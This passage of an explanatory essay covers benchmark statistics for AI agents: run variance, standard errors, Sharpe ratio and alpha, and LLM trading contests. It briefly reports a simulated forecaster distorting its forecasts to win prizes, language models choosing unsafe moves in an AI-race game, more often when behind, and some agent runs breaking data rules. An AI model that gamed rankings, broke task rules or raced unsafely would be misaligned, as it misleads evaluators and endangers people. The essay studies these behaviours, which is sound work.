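The paradox depends on having some very accurate contestants. When Aldous shifted the range of errors to between 0.15 and 0.45, greater accuracy made a contestant more likely to win, though the winner was still often outside the best few. He also points out that his contestants' errors are independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, which would leave fewer lucky outliers.

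A longer tournament reduces the problem, but slowly. In MacKay's calculation, a forecast that is off by 0.1 loses 0.01 points per question on average, while luck on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Averaging over *n* questions divides that standard deviation by √n, so after 100 questions it is still about as large as the average loss. His 16% and 2% chances of beating a perfect forecaster, over 100 and 400 questions respectively, are for a single rival. If 30 rivals are each off by 0.1 and their errors are independent, at least one will almost certainly beat the perfect forecaster over 100 questions, and over 400 the chance is still about a half.

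Nobody knows the true probabilities of real events, so MacKay also gives a rule for comparing two forecasters directly. If their forecasts typically differ by 0.1, their average scores over 100 questions should differ by more than 0.02 before anyone concludes that one is better. He won his department's 64-match tournament in 2010 by 0.002 and admits he was probably lucky.

Prizes for the top places also give forecasters a reason to distort their forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others on five questions. With honest forecasts, it finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not much more than the 9.7% expected from a random draw. Distorting its forecasts on two questions raised this to 17.3%. That figure comes from the best of many simulated distortions, so the real gain is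 probably slightly smaller. The incentive to distort any one forecast was much weaker when the competition had more than about ten questions.

Some people do gamble like this. After 2014, MacKay's department switched to a logarithmic score, which gives minus infinity to anyone who calls an outcome impossible that then happens. Some players still made all-or-nothing forecasts towards the end and finished on minus infinity.

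### Who takes the risk in AI

A developer chooses which model and settings to submit to a leaderboard, so it can choose a more variable policy or enter several versions. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, assume that developers want to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible. Developers in their analysis choose which abilities to invest in, not how variable to make a model, so the paper is not evidence that developers gamble. But the goal they assume can favor variance. In the standard rating formula, the chance of winning a comparison is an S-shaped function of the difference in ability. The curve bends upward when a model is behind, so more variance helps its developer, and downward when the model is ahead, so more variance hurts.

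Raman and colleagues also find that the top of LM Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of answers, has become more crowded over time. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds several models in the leading tier on 12 of 14 benchmarks. Contest theory predicts the most gambling and the least informative winners under these conditions. Neither paper tests whether developers respond by choosing riskier models.

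Training can also produce a risky policy without anyone intending it. Suppose a training process samples ten answers to each question and reinforces only the best one. The style of answer whose scores vary most then has an advantage, even if its average score is slightly lower. In the *KARL* experiments, models trained with binary rewards stopped abstaining, a related effect that occurred without any ranking.

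The third possibility is that a model takes more risk because its prompt describes a competition. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play companies racing to develop AI. In each round a player makes either a safe move, which advances it by 1 step, or an unsafe move, which advances it by 1.5 steps and earns it more immediately. Nobody knows in advance when the race will end. The player ahead at the end wins a large prize but may lose everything, and this risk rises with the share of its moves that were unsafe.

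In races with three to five players, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 19.7% of the time when it was leading and 33.1% when it was last. Lagging fund managers behave similarly, and so did people playing a two-person version of the game, who chose the unsafe move more often when they were behind, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). When the prompt gave GPT-5-nano a risk-loving persona, the pattern reversed, and it made unsafe moves 63.2% of the time when leading and 50.2% when last. GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe moves about 85% of the time regardless of its position.

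These figures are hard to interpret because Pham and colleagues did not assign positions at random. Unsafe moves put a player ahead, so players who take more risks tend to lead. That could explain part of the reversed pattern, but it would mask some of the original one, so GPT-5-nano's response to falling behind may be stronger than it looks. It is also unclear how well small models understand the game. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model the team tested separately, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.

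Taking risks can help a model win when it competes with other models. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 played aggressively and won 31% of the time in games against other models, while the more conservative Gemini and Qwen won 8% and 12%. Variance alone probably does not explain the difference, because GPT-5.4's wins in these mixed games were smaller and more frequent than its wins against copies of itself. GPT-5.4 may have pushed cautious opponents out, or it may just be a better player.

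The unsafe move in the race game changes the average payoff as well as the spread, so a model could choose it without preferring risk. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) describes a design that avoids this problem by having a model choose among three investments that each lose 10% of the stake on average and differ only in how much the outcome varies. To test the effect of competition, an experimenter could randomly split identical models into two groups, offer both the same choices, and tell only one group that the highest final balance wins a prize. If that group chose more variable investments than the other group, the prize would be the cause.

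## Measuring how much a score varies between runs

A rule or contest that rewards variance does little harm if the policies' scores hardly vary between runs. To measure this variation, testers should run every policy several times on the same tasks, with the same model version, prompt, tools and time limit. They should keep the result for every task in every run, because run totals do not show whether a policy solves the same tasks each time.

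Repeated runs are needed even at temperature zero. The model should then always pick its most likely next word, but tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change the choice. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3-32B ten times at temperature zero on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, and the share of tasks it solved ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. On one task, two runs matched for the first 93 tokens (word fragments) and then differed by a few words. In one run the agent searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole folder and fixed the problem.

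### Splitting the variance

With *n* tasks and *k* runs of each, the standard error (SE) of the average score is given by

SE² = τ²/n + σ²/(nk),

where τ² and σ² are again the variances across and within tasks. More runs shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. Agent A, which solves the same 60 tasks every time, keeps its standard error of 4.9 points however often testers run it. With five runs, the standard error of the erratic agent B falls to 2.2 points.

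Most agents fall between the two. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks five times each. It solves 40 tasks every time, 30 never, and the other 30 three times out of five, for a score of 58%. For a task with a pass rate of *p*, the estimated variance within the task is p(1 − p) × k/(k − 1). This is 0.30 for each of the 30 mixed tasks and zero for the rest, so σ² is 0.09. The 100 task averages have a variance of 0.173, but that still includes some run luck, σ²/5 or 0.018. Subtracting it leaves a τ² of about 0.155. The standard error is therefore

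√(0.155/100 + 0.09/500) = 0.042,

or 4.2 points. It would have been 5.0 points with one run, and no number of runs could bring it below 3.9. For a reader who cares only about these 100 tasks, the first term drops out and the standard error is 1.3 points.

The subtraction matters most when comparing two similar models, because the task variance in their score difference is small and the leftover run variance can be much larger. Wang tested this on five real answers to each maths question. Without the subtraction, the estimated task variance was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 questions. Adding questions does not help, because every question contributes the same bias.

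A more common mistake is to treat the 500 results as if they came from 500 different tasks, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs, the correct standard error was 7.3 points and the mistaken one was 2.5. The mistaken figure also keeps shrinking as testers add runs, even though the extra runs don't cover any new tasks.

### How consistent an agent is

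The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of the variance in single attempts that comes from lasting differences between tasks:

ICC = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The ICC is 1 for agent A, 0 for agent B and 0.63 for the agent in the example. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses it to measure how reliable a single trial is. But the ICC depends on the tasks as well as the agent, so adding 100 impossible tasks to the example would raise it to 0.78 without making the agent more consistent.

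Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 long professional tasks in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*. The model passed 19.3% of attempts. It passed 24 tasks at least once, and 12 of those (13.8% of all tasks) on every run. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, so differences between tasks made up 78% of the total (an ICC of 0.78). The ICC is high partly because the model failed the other 63 tasks on every run. With these variances, the average score has a standard error of about 4.2 points after five runs, and more runs of the same tasks could only lower it to about 4.1.

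The variation between runs was concentrated in a minority of tasks. Scores had a standard deviation of 0.007 on the median task, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.350 on the 22 tasks where the result changed between fail, partial credit and pass. When the team repeated the exercise on 50 of the 87 tasks, they expected the result to change on about 13, but it changed on 23. They take this as a sign that five runs give only a rough estimate of stability. The difference is large enough that something in the model service may also have changed.

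### Tasks and runs that share their luck

The standard error formula assumes that tasks are independent draws. Many benchmarks break this assumption by taking several tasks from the same software project or asking several questions about the same text. An agent that copes badly with one project is likely to fail many of its tasks together. If each source supplies *m* tasks and the results of two tasks from the same source have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

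1 + (m − 1)r.

With 100 tasks from ten projects and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the benchmark is only as informative as 36 independent tasks.

The remedy is to resample whole clusters. In each round of the bootstrap, the analyst draws projects with replacement and keeps all the tasks and runs that belong to each one. Repeated runs of one task are also a cluster, so they must stay together. Miller worked out the equivalent formulas for language-model tests. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, the correct standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones. Wang does not account for clustering, so his error bars may be too narrow for benchmarks whose tasks share sources.

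Milletarì and Kundu compared a language model before and after extra training on 507 tasks from five simulated businesses. The model's pass rate rose by 3.9 points in retail, 14.5 points in banking, and about 9 points in each of the other three. They report a standard error of about one point for each gain, which would make the standard error of the average gain 0.5 points. But if the five businesses are treated as a sample from a wider population, the spread between their gains gives a standard error of about 1.7 points, more than three times as large.

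Results can also vary more than they would if attempts were independent. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, 2026) models scores on AIME 2025, a maths competition, and Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools. A standard model, in which success depends only on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty, fitted the data much better once it allowed for extra spread, known as *overdispersion*. The ranking of agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995, but the usual methods substantially understated the uncertainty.

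Overdispersion can arise because some tasks happen to suit one agent, or because attempts in the same run share a fault, such as an overloaded server. Analysts can check for a shared fault by comparing the standard deviation of the runs' overall scores with √(σ²/n), the value for independent attempts. If the observed value is clearly larger, attempts in the same run tend to succeed or fail together, and analysts should resample runs as well as tasks.

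### How many runs to plan

Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of Δ between two policies, at the usual 5% significance level. If run totals have a standard deviation of *s*, each policy needs about

k = 16s²/Δ²

runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, temperature and agent software ten times each. The standard deviations of the run totals were between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, detecting a gain of 2 points takes 9 runs of each agent, and a gain of 1 point takes 36. For the steadiest combination, 8 runs would be enough to detect 1 point, and for the least steady it would take 51. These counts deal only with run luck. Thirty-six runs can show that one agent solves more of these 500 tasks, but not that it would solve more of another 500.

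An evaluation with a single task needs far more runs, because there are no other tasks to average over. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent software and model 52 times. The score was the chance that the program would rank a late flight above a punctual one. Among runs that followed the rules, the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, while the six pairings' averages differed by at most 0.0095. When two pairings used the same model and were compared on three runs each, the worse one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Yet every run that followed the rules improved on the original program, so one run was enough to show that the agents helped.

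Fewer runs are enough when the policies differ widely. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, varied an agent's instructions, time limit and underlying model on four scientific tasks. They calculated a different ICC, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between configurations. If this share is *c* for one run, then for the average of *k* runs it is

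kc / (1 + (k − 1)c).

Among runs that clearly beat a trivial answer, *c* was 0.46, and about five runs brought the share to 0.8, a common standard for reliability. That many runs is enough to tell good configurations from bad ones in general, but not to detect a one-point difference between two configurations.

Comparing models question by question also saves runs. The variance of the difference between models A and B is

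Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B),

and the covariance is large when both find the same questions hard. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them, a comparison of separate averages can detect a gap of about 12 points. Pairing the answers lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each question as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

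Wang also found a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published scores. If two models each answer *n* questions once and have similar accuracy *p*, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about √(p(1 − p)/n). For two agents that solve about 60% of 500 tasks, that is 2.2 points, so a gap of less than about 4.3 points could easily be luck. Lowering the temperature may not help much. On one programming benchmark, it reduced run luck but increased task luck, and the total stayed about the same.

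### Too few tasks or too erratic an agent

A leaderboard with too few tasks can fail to separate agents even when their scores vary little between runs. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on 89 command-line tasks, with at least five attempts at each. When an analysis of the public results for 26 agents resampled whole tasks, 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were too close to separate, as were 23% of all possible pairs. The agents were fairly consistent, with ICCs between 0.5 and 0.8. At five attempts per task, this means luck between runs accounts for only 5% to 17% of the squared standard error of an agent's score. Most of the uncertainty came from having only 89 tasks. Treating all 52,104 attempts as independent would have halved the error bars and made many of these ties look like real differences.

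An agent can be unreliable for its users even when its average score is well measured. Sediqin and colleagues examined runs of newer agents on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and found that 68 of 180 recorded passes were not repeated in all five runs. Claude Fable 5.1 accounted for 21 of those 68.

To find out what is blurring a particular comparison, testers can split the variance of the gap itself:

SE² = τ_D²/n + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/(nk).

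Here τ_D² is the variance, across tasks, of the difference between the two agents' success chances. Consider two hypothetical pairs. In the first, both agents are steady (σ² = 0.06 each) but good at different tasks (τ_D² = 0.08). In the second, both are erratic (σ² = 0.15 each) but find the same tasks hard (τ_D² = 0.01). The standard errors of their gaps, in points, would be:

| Pair | 89 tasks, 5 runs | 89 tasks, 25 runs | 445 tasks, 5 runs |
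|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agents, different strengths | 3.4 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Erratic agents, similar strengths | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

If the steady agents are 3 points apart, extra runs cannot settle which is better, because they cannot bring the standard error below 3.0. For the erratic agents, 20 more runs nearly halve the standard error. New tasks lower it for both pairs and use the same number of attempts as the extra runs, but someone has to write and check the tasks.

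### Runs that never finish

Crashes and time-outs leave some runs without a score, and averaging only the completed runs hides the variance these failures cause. Suppose an agent scores 0.8 in three runs and times out in two. Its average over the completed runs is 0.8, with no variation. If the time-outs count as zero, the average drops to 0.48 and the standard deviation rises to 0.44.

Wiedmann and colleagues found that 42% of their configurations completed some of their five runs but not others. Their scores cover only completed runs, which can distort comparisons. With a longer time limit, the smallest model completed more runs but had a lower average score. The drop disappeared when they compared only configurations with at least three completed runs at every time limit, so part of the drop came from weak runs that would have timed out under a shorter limit.

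If an agent runs out of time or crashes its own program, the attempt should count as a failure. If the tester's server goes down, the tester should repeat the run. Sediqin and colleagues reasonably exclude runs that ended because credit ran out or the test environment went down. But only 87 of their 108 tasks had five complete runs with Sonnet, and the other 21 may not be typical. If Sonnet had failed all 21 of those tasks, its pass rate would be 15.5% instead of 19.3%.

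Excluding runs changes the measured variance. In the flight-delay experiment, ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the rules on using data. Leaving out those ten lowered the typical standard deviation from 0.0133 to 0.0107. Testers should therefore decide which runs to exclude before they see the scores, and publish the number of excluded and unfinished runs next to the average.

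## Adjusting scores for risk and for easy gains

Once testers have measured how much a score varies, they can try to correct for it. Two standard corrections from finance are the Sharpe ratio, which divides an average gain by the risk taken to earn it, and alpha, which subtracts the gain that anyone could have had. Both apply directly to AI agents that trade, but they need adapting for other benchmarks, where the Sharpe ratio in particular can mislead.

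### The Sharpe ratio and its error

If *r* is an entrant's return in each period and *f* is the safe return, the Sharpe ratio is

SR = mean(r − f) / SD(r − f).

The steadier of the two funds in the first section has a ratio of 0.5. Keeping half the money in cash, or borrowing to double the investment, changes the mean and the standard deviation in the same proportion. The ratio stays the same, so a fund can't improve its ranking just by borrowing.

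The mean and the standard deviation are both estimates, and Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how uncertain this makes the ratio. For *T* independent returns that follow a bell curve, its standard error is about

√((1 + SR²/2) / T).

After ten years of annual returns, the fund's ratio of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.34, so the true ratio could easily be zero. Benhamou (2018) explains in *Connecting Sharpe ratio and Student t-statistic, and beyond* that multiplying the ratio by √T gives the *t-statistic*, the number of standard errors between the average excess return and zero. A fund with a true ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years to reach an expected t of 2, roughly the usual threshold for significance.

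Recording returns daily instead of yearly hardly reduces the luck in an average return, which depends on the length of the record. With one year of daily returns, the annual ratio has a standard error of about 1 and a 95% interval about 3.9 wide. Jackson Wang bootstrapped 26 entries to rta-bench-1, the benchmark behind *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, and found that the median interval was just as wide.

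Analysts usually turn a monthly ratio into an annual one by multiplying it by √12, which is wrong if one month's return helps to predict the next. Lo found that this could overstate a hedge fund's annual ratio by as much as 65%, and that correcting the error could greatly change how the funds ranked. Getmansky, Lo and Makarov trace part of the problem to funds that report smoother returns than their true ones, which makes the funds look less risky. A tester would make a similar mistake by scaling up a ratio from single attempts to a whole benchmark when the same chance factors affect several attempts.

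### Alpha as the part left over

Alpha is the intercept of a regression of the entrant's excess return on the market's:

r − f = α + β(m − f) + ε.

Here *m* is the market's return, *β* (beta) is how strongly the entrant's return moves with it, and *ε* is the luck left over in each period. Suppose the safe rate is 4%, the market returns 12%, and a trader with a beta of 1.5 returns 15%. The trader beat the market by 3 points, but an index fund bought with some borrowed money would have earned 4 + 1.5 × 8 = 16%, so the trader's alpha is 15 − 16 = −1%.

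Analysts add a term for each further exposure, such as a preference for small companies. The standard error of alpha is roughly the standard deviation of ε divided by √T, so estimating alpha reliably also takes a long record. A trader with a positive alpha can double it by borrowing to double every position, so analysts often divide alpha by the standard deviation of ε to compare traders who take different amounts of risk.

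### What these would mean on a benchmark

Some of the translation from finance to AI benchmarks rests on published methods, and some is only an analogy:

| In finance | On a benchmark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Score on a task or a run | Analogy |
| Safe return | Score of a baseline, such as blind guessing or a simple rule | Published: *Foresight Arena* subtracts the market's own forecast |
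| Market return | Average score of other agents on the same task | Published as task difficulty, for example by Buran and Čadek |
| Exposure to extra attempts | Gain from five tries instead of one | Published as pass@k |
| Exposure to compute and tools | Gain from longer reasoning, a search engine and so on | Analogy |
| Sharpe ratio and alpha | Excess score over its standard deviation, and a regression intercept | Published for trading agents, analogy elsewhere |

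A regression for an ordinary benchmark might look like this:

score = α + β × (task difficulty) + γ × (log of attempts) + δ × (log of compute) + ε.

The intercept is the predicted score when every other term is zero, so it can be interpreted only if zero means something for each term. For example, the zeros could stand for a task of average difficulty, one attempt and a standard amount of compute. In finance, zero already has a meaning, because a safe deposit earns zero excess return.

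The exposures are also harder to separate from skill. Anyone can buy an index fund, so nobody deserves credit for its return. Anyone can buy extra compute too, but a model that gains more from it than other models has a real advantage, and testers have to decide whether to count that as skill. If an agent always gets five tries, no regression on its own scores can separate the effect of the tries from the agent's ability. Rerunning the agent with one try would measure the effect of the extra tries directly. Regression is more useful when a rerun is impossible, as with a market that has already closed.

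### Where the Sharpe ratio fails

For a single pass-or-fail attempt with a success chance of *p*, the average score is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). With a baseline of zero, the Sharpe ratio is

p / √(p(1 − p)) = √(p / (1 − p)).

On pass/fail tasks, the mean score divided by its standard deviation is 1 for an agent that succeeds half the time, 2 at 80% and 3 at 90%. This ratio always rises with the success rate, so both rank agents in the same order. Subtracting a fixed baseline from the mean, such as the 25% that blind guessing earns on four-option questions, doesn't change the ranking.

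The ratio misleads in a different way when it is calculated across whole runs. Agent A solves the same 60 tasks every time, so its standard deviation between runs is zero and its ratio is infinite. An agent that solves the same single task every time also has an infinite ratio. It therefore ranks far above Agent B, which solves 60 tasks on average with a standard deviation of 4.9 and has a ratio of about 12.

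An unusually good run can also lower the ratio. If an agent beats the baseline by 9, 10, 11 and 10 points in four runs, its ratio is 12.2. If it had beaten the baseline by 30 points instead of 10 in the last run, the ratio would fall to 1.5, although no run got worse.

Rare disasters are the more dangerous case. Suppose one trader gains 4% in 19 periods out of 20 and loses 40% in the other, while a second tosses a fair coin each period to gain 11.4% or lose 7.8%. Both average 1.8% per period with a standard deviation of 9.6%. If the safe return is zero, both have a Sharpe ratio of 0.19, because the ratio then depends only on the mean and the standard deviation.

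In practice the first trader usually looks even better. There is a 36% chance that 20 periods pass without the disaster, in which case the record shows a 4% gain every time and an infinite ratio. Lo's formula for bell-shaped returns understates this uncertainty. The standard error grows when large losses are more common than large gains, and for this trader it should be almost 40% higher than the formula gives.

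### A measure that resists gaming

A manager who knows nothing about the market can exploit these flaws. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, show that selling options raises the Sharpe ratio, because it swaps rare large gains for steady income and adds occasional large losses. A manager can also raise the ratio by cutting risk after a lucky start, so that the good early returns dominate, or by taking more risk after a bad start, so that later returns outweigh the early losses. Managers can manipulate standard regression alphas too.

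Their replacement, the *manipulation-proof performance measure*, is

Θ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln[ (1/T) Σ ((1 + r) / (1 + f))^(1−ρ) ].

The sum runs over the T periods, Δt is the length of a period in years, and ρ sets how heavily the measure penalizes risk. Θ is the steady yearly growth above the safe rate that an investor with that dislike of risk would accept in place of the actual returns. Goetzmann and colleagues choose ρ so that an investor with no special information would do best to hold the market. For US stocks, this gives a ρ between about 2 and 4.

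With ρ = 3 and one-year periods, the coin-tossing trader scores +0.5% a year and the trader who risks the 40% loss scores −0.9%, even though their Sharpe ratios are equal. The measure gives large losses much more weight than large gains of the same size. It also adds up a separate contribution from each period, so a manager has no reason to change the amount of risk after a good or bad start.

When Θ is used outside trading, a single failed task makes the score minus infinity if failure counts as losing everything and ρ is above 1. A tester could set a floor on the loss, but the ranking would then depend on where the floor was set.

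Θ also can't account for a disaster that hasn't happened. The risky trader gets through 20 periods unharmed in 36% of cases, and Θ is then 3.9%, the same as for someone who can really earn 4% every period.

Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, show how general this problem is. Suppose an unskilled manager wants to appear to beat the safe rate by 10% a year. Each year the manager makes a fair bet that pays 10% with a probability of 1/1.1, or 91%, and otherwise loses everything. Selling options against a rare event is close to such a bet. The probability of winning five years in a row is 1/1.1⁵, or 62%, so about 62 of every 100 unskilled managers would have a perfect record after five years.

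No statistic calculated from returns alone can separate these 62 from a manager who has the skill, because their returns are identical. Foster and Young conclude that holding back bonuses for several years, or reclaiming them after a loss, doesn't solve the problem either. To tell the managers apart, an investor has to see their positions. An evaluator of AI agents often has more to go on than an investor, because it can read the logs of what an agent did as well as its score (see "Safety scores and rare failures").

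The trick has a limit, because a fair bet has at most a 1/M chance of multiplying money by M. Doubling the money is therefore weak evidence of skill, but a twentyfold gain would be hard to fake.

### Ninety-one runs and no significant alpha

rta-bench-1 is the most thorough use of alpha on AI agents so far. Its agents trade the stocks of 56 large US companies in replays of three markets. The S&P 500 fund SPY gained 12.1% in the 2026 rally, lost 18.6% in the 2022 bear market and gained 17.2% in 2020, despite falling by a third that spring. Every fifth trading day, an agent receives prices, indicators and headlines and decides what to buy and sell. It can hold at most ten stocks and cannot bet on prices falling. The six models range from Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

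Jackson Wang regressed each run's daily returns on four exposures: the market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners. None of the 91 alphas was significant, and the largest t-statistic was 1.79 in absolute value. In the median run, the exposures made up 78% of the return. This share is calculated from absolute sizes, so a run that gained 8 points from exposures and lost 2 through alpha would count as 80%.

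In 2022, every model lost less than SPY on average, so all of them would have looked successful on a leaderboard of raw returns. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 8.4%, about ten points less than the market, but its alpha was −8.9% a year. Its beta was only 0.46, and most of the agents also leaned away from growth stocks, which fell hardest. Llama had the highest average alpha of any model in any period, +7.7% a year in 2020, but this was almost certainly luck, because it usually bought one stock and held it.

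It is unremarkable that none of the 91 runs gave a significant result. The runs cover only 18 combinations of model and period, and runs of the same combination tend to have similar results. With 18 independent tests, the chance of no significant result is about 40%. If all 91 runs were independent, we would expect four or five significant results by chance alone, and the chance of getting none would be under 1%.

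It is also weak evidence that the agents had no skill. The median standard error of a single run's alpha is 7.2% a year. If an agent had a true alpha of 5% a year, which would be exceptional for a fund manager, one run would be enough to detect it only about 11% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 16 years of returns.

The average alpha over all the runs was −2.3% a year. Its 95% interval runs from −4.7% to just above zero (+0.1%), so the models are unlikely to have much general skill at picking stocks. Wang calculated this interval by resampling the 18 combinations of model and market. Since all six models traded the same three markets, the true uncertainty may be somewhat larger.

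One run per model is also too few to rank most of the models, because changing only the seed moved returns by 5.2 points on average.

### Trades compared with random stocks

A year gives only one return but hundreds of trades. Wang therefore compared each trade with the same trade in a random stock from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. ("Choosing a no-skill model and testing against it" covers similar comparisons.) Without skill, a run's average trade would have a percentile rank of 50 among the random versions. The actual mean rank was 54. When Wang instead replaced every holding in a portfolio with a random stock from its sector and kept the weights, the mean rank was 48.

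This comparison removes an exposure that a comparison with the market index leaves in. The benchmark's 56 stocks are today's largest companies, so anyone choosing from the list in 2020 was choosing among companies that went on to do well. Holding all 56 equally returned 40.1% that year, 23 percentage points more than SPY. Over all three periods, the stocks that agents bought beat SPY by 1.01% in the following 20 trading days, but the stocks they sold beat it by 0.94%, so the gain on the stocks they bought is little evidence of skill.

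Seven of the 91 runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, whereas chance would put about 4.6 in each tail. Some runs may have involved good choices and others bad ones, but the same pattern would appear without any skill if the random runs varied too little. Agents kept buying stocks with positive news, so their trades probably tended to do well or badly together. Randomly chosen stocks have no such common feature, so their luck averages out, and the real runs would spread further in both directions than the random ones.

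The excess is too small to settle this, because thirteen extreme runs instead of nine would happen about 12% of the time even if all the runs were independent. If skill were the cause, the same model should keep landing in the same tail in future runs with new seeds and in new markets.

Other evidence also points to exposure. In paired tests, hiding the headlines changed returns by only −0.3 points on average, with an interval from −3.4 to +2.7. A one-line instruction in the prompt to hold 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets cut the share of money that GPT-5.6 Luna kept in stocks by 30 points and reduced its largest fall from a peak (drawdown) by 9 points. The instruction did not improve the model's choice of stocks, but it would have helped the model in a ranking by drawdown.

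Alpha in this regression can also include the effect of bad timing. In 2020 the agents held 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at the bottom and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. A regression with one fixed beta for the whole year can't account for these changes, so alpha probably includes part of their cost. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash had alphas of −8.4% and −9.2% in that period, and some of this may reflect panic selling rather than poor stock picks.

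### Exposure sets the level, selection sets the order

Data on what an agent held each day avoids the fixed-beta problem. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested ten models on the 300 large Chinese companies in the CSI300 index from January 2024 to April 2026. For each day they estimated what the market as a whole and nine styles, such as momentum and volatility, had paid across all the stocks. They then applied those figures to the agent's actual holdings:

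portfolio return = common return + Σ (style exposure × style return) + α,

where α is the sum of each holding's weight times the part of that stock's return that neither the market nor its style explains.

Five of the ten models beat the index, which gained 36.9%. Yet nine had a negative alpha, and the tenth, Claude Opus 4.7, had +0.2%. Averaged over repeated runs, five of the results were:

| Model | Return from exposures | Selection alpha | Portfolio return |
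|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +71.0% | −0.7% | +70.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +51.6% | +0.2% | +51.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | +51.8% | −14.9% | +36.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +61.6% | −43.0% | +18.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +54.1% | −77.8% | −23.7% |

Zhu and colleagues' figures don't really support their claim that the alpha ranking "diverges sharply" from the ranking by return. The two rankings have a rank correlation of 0.83, and much of the difference comes from GPT-5.5, which drops from second place to sixth. But the leaderboard uses each model's median run, while the alphas are averages over runs. If both rankings use averages, the correlation is 0.95. All ten agents earned between 47% and 71% from exposures, which is why most of them made money, but most of the differences between them come from alpha.

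The worst alphas may partly reflect trading costs rather than bad choices. The four models at the bottom turned over their portfolios 73 to 101 times a year, compared with 14 to 44 times for the other six. The attribution also has no standard errors, and an alpha of +0.2% over more than two years is no evidence of skill.

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) tested FinMem and FinAgent, two older published trading agents built on language models, over longer periods. Both did worse than simple market strategies once the paper controlled for selective choices of stocks and dates.

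### Gains from memory and early news

Some easy gains don't show up as market or style exposure, so testers have to remove them from the test. One source is memory, since a model asked to trade in 2022 may have learned what happened that year from its training data. Given no data, GPT-5.6 Luna guessed how individual stocks moved in 2022, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training data ended.

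Both benchmarks therefore replace company names and dates with aliases. To test their aliases, Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify the stocks, and no model's first guess was right more than 3% of the time. The aliases also changed how the Chinese model Step-3.5-Flash behaved. Given only a list of stock codes, it traded when the codes were real and kept all its money in cash when they were aliases.

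Agents don't always profit from what they remember. In 43 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the names were visible, Wang found that showing the names raised returns by 1.3 points and beta by 0.21, mostly because the agents held more of the market.

Backtests can also make easy gains by using news before it was published. Many match headlines to prices by date, so a headline published five minutes after the market closes counts as known at the close. Wang tested a simple rule that bought after good company results and bet on a fall after bad ones. It earned 0.32% per trade with headlines matched by date, but lost 0.07% when it could use only headlines already published and had to trade at the next opening price. A regression would have counted much of the false profit as alpha.

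### Short contests and the price of a trade

Alpha Arena, the cryptocurrency contest from the first section, provides much less evidence. The research lab Nof1 started it in October 2025, told the six models to maximise profit, and let them borrow money. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, published during the contest, warns that early successes may be luck and reports that the rankings had varied from run to run.

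The first season lasted 17 days, so an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of at least √(365/17), or 4.6. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max won with $12,231 and DeepSeek finished with $10,489, while the other four lost 42% to 59%. By Foster and Young's argument, someone with no skill could arrange a fair bet with an 82% chance of turning $10,000 into $12,231.

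To discourage reckless bets, Nof1 also showed each model its current Sharpe ratio at every decision. A trader would need that information to manipulate the ratio in the way Goetzmann and colleagues describe, though Nof1 doesn't report any model doing so.

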